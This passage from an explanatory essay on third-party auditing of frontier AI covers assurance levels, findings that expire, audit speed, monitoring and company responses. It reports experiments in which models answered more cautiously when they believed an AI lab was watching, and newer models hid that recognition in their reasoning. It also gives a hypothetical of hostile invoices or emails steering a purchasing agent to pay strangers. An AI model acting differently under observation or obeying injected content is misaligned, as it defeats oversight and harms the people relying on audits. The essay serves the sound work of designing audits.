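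A manager who read that entry after the joint test would know at once that the claim was no longer supported. The "taken on trust" item matters just as much when the evidence is someone else's certificate, because the auditor has checked the certificate but not the facts behind it.

Some of the evidence may have to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted reports for the public, with full versions for the company's board and sometimes for regulators. A redacted report can still show which findings depend on others. For example, it might omit how an attacker could reach the log server but state that the compliance finding depends on that server's security.

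### Four assurance levels

Two audits of the same claim can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions apply mainly to a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less, verify more claims directly and examine the whole range of relevant systems, processes and risks.

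AAL-1 matched best practice in AI when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, and they recommend it as the starting point for frontier developers in general. AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

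AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, were not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions. This is much harder than finding honest mistakes, because a deceptive company can choose which records to falsify. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make both levels feasible.

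The levels are meant for frontier developers, mostly those that keep their weights private, and don't cover companies that only use other people's models. The manufacturing company therefore couldn't claim an AAL for its purchasing agent, but its auditors could borrow the idea by marking what they verified themselves and what they took on trust. They should do this for each finding because, as with grades of auditor independence, the weakest part can undermine the rest. A single grade could hide the difference between a carefully tested capability result and a compliance verdict based on the company's word.

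*Frontier AI Auditing* openly advocates the practice it describes, and many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, the company behind the joint offering with the AICPA. More auditing could bring these organisations more work, which is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends. It is a weaker reason to doubt the paper's distinction between verified and unverified claims, because readers can judge that distinction without trusting the authors.

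### When findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change models and software, and people change how they use them. They propose that each finding come with its assumptions and validity conditions, and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

For the purchasing agent, the capability finding might lapse when the developer replaces the model or the company changes the filter. The security finding might also lapse when the agent gets a new tool or permission. The compliance finding concerns payments made between July and September, so a new model in December can't void it, although new evidence about the log can. A program could compare the current settings with the listed conditions every night and mark the affected findings as lapsed.

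The conditions need careful drafting. If every small update voids the security finding, the company will rarely have a valid one. If only "major" changes count and the company decides what is major, the finding may never expire. One solution is a short check after each update, such as rerunning the 500 stored questions and 100 hostile invoices. The auditors would then repeat the full tests only after a change that fit a set definition of "major" or altered the results of the short check.

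If auditors retest a model on a fixed date each 91-day quarter, a change made on a random day goes untested for about 45 days on average. Retesting whenever the version changes avoids most of that wait, provided the developer announces the change or the auditors detect it.

### Whether audits can keep up

The objection to integrated audits is that they are too slow for systems that change this quickly. An AIUC-1 assessment alone typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. METR found that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 1.8-fold during a three-month audit and tenfold in a year, so the report could be out of date when the auditors publish it. Krywko adds that systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors can't just speed up an established procedure.

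Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should examine some things more often than others. Governance and safety culture change slowly and need a thorough assessment only occasionally. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a review. Automated monitoring can track what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour through its API and the settings of the software around it.

This answers much of the objection, because auditors no longer have to repeat the slow part of an audit whenever the fast part changes. It also favours staged audits over integrated ones, since auditors can reopen one finding without reassembling the whole team. But monitoring is much better at detecting changes in a known measurement than at finding a new kind of failure. A nightly check of the purchasing agent's settings would not have revealed that the export tool could overwrite the log.

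Models may also behave differently for a monitor than for anyone else. Krywko describes experiments by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, that changed who a model believed it was talking to while keeping the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help people anticipate problems. Sampling and advance testing catch different faults, so auditors need both.

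Monitoring also keeps auditors close to the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies, with access comparable to the companies' own risk teams. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office and social life with staff may find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the auditors would reduce this risk, but each new team would have to learn the system again, and there isn't time for that when systems change quickly.

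### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit improves safety only if someone responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that AI companies respond to evaluations. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

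The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

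The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, since a developer can fix a fault without announcing it or crediting whoever found it. Brundage and colleagues cite British and American government tests that found safety issues, which developers addressed before release. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has quietly fixed a fault or left it alone. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies could respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults, verifying the fixes and following up.

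An audit contract can include such procedures. The manufacturing company could agree to answer every adverse finding within 30 days and pay for a retest of each repair. The auditors would publish whether the repair worked, as they could with the 60 new attempts to alter the log. This would reveal any failure to respond but would not force the company to stop using the agent.

A scheme can also fail because it assesses the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

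The same could happen in a staged audit if the company alone sets the terms in step 1. The purchasing agent's audit excluded refunds. If the agent could also issue refunds, a hostile email might get it to send money to a stranger without affecting any of the eight results. The auditors should be able to extend the audit's boundary themselves, and their report should state who asked for each exclusion and why.
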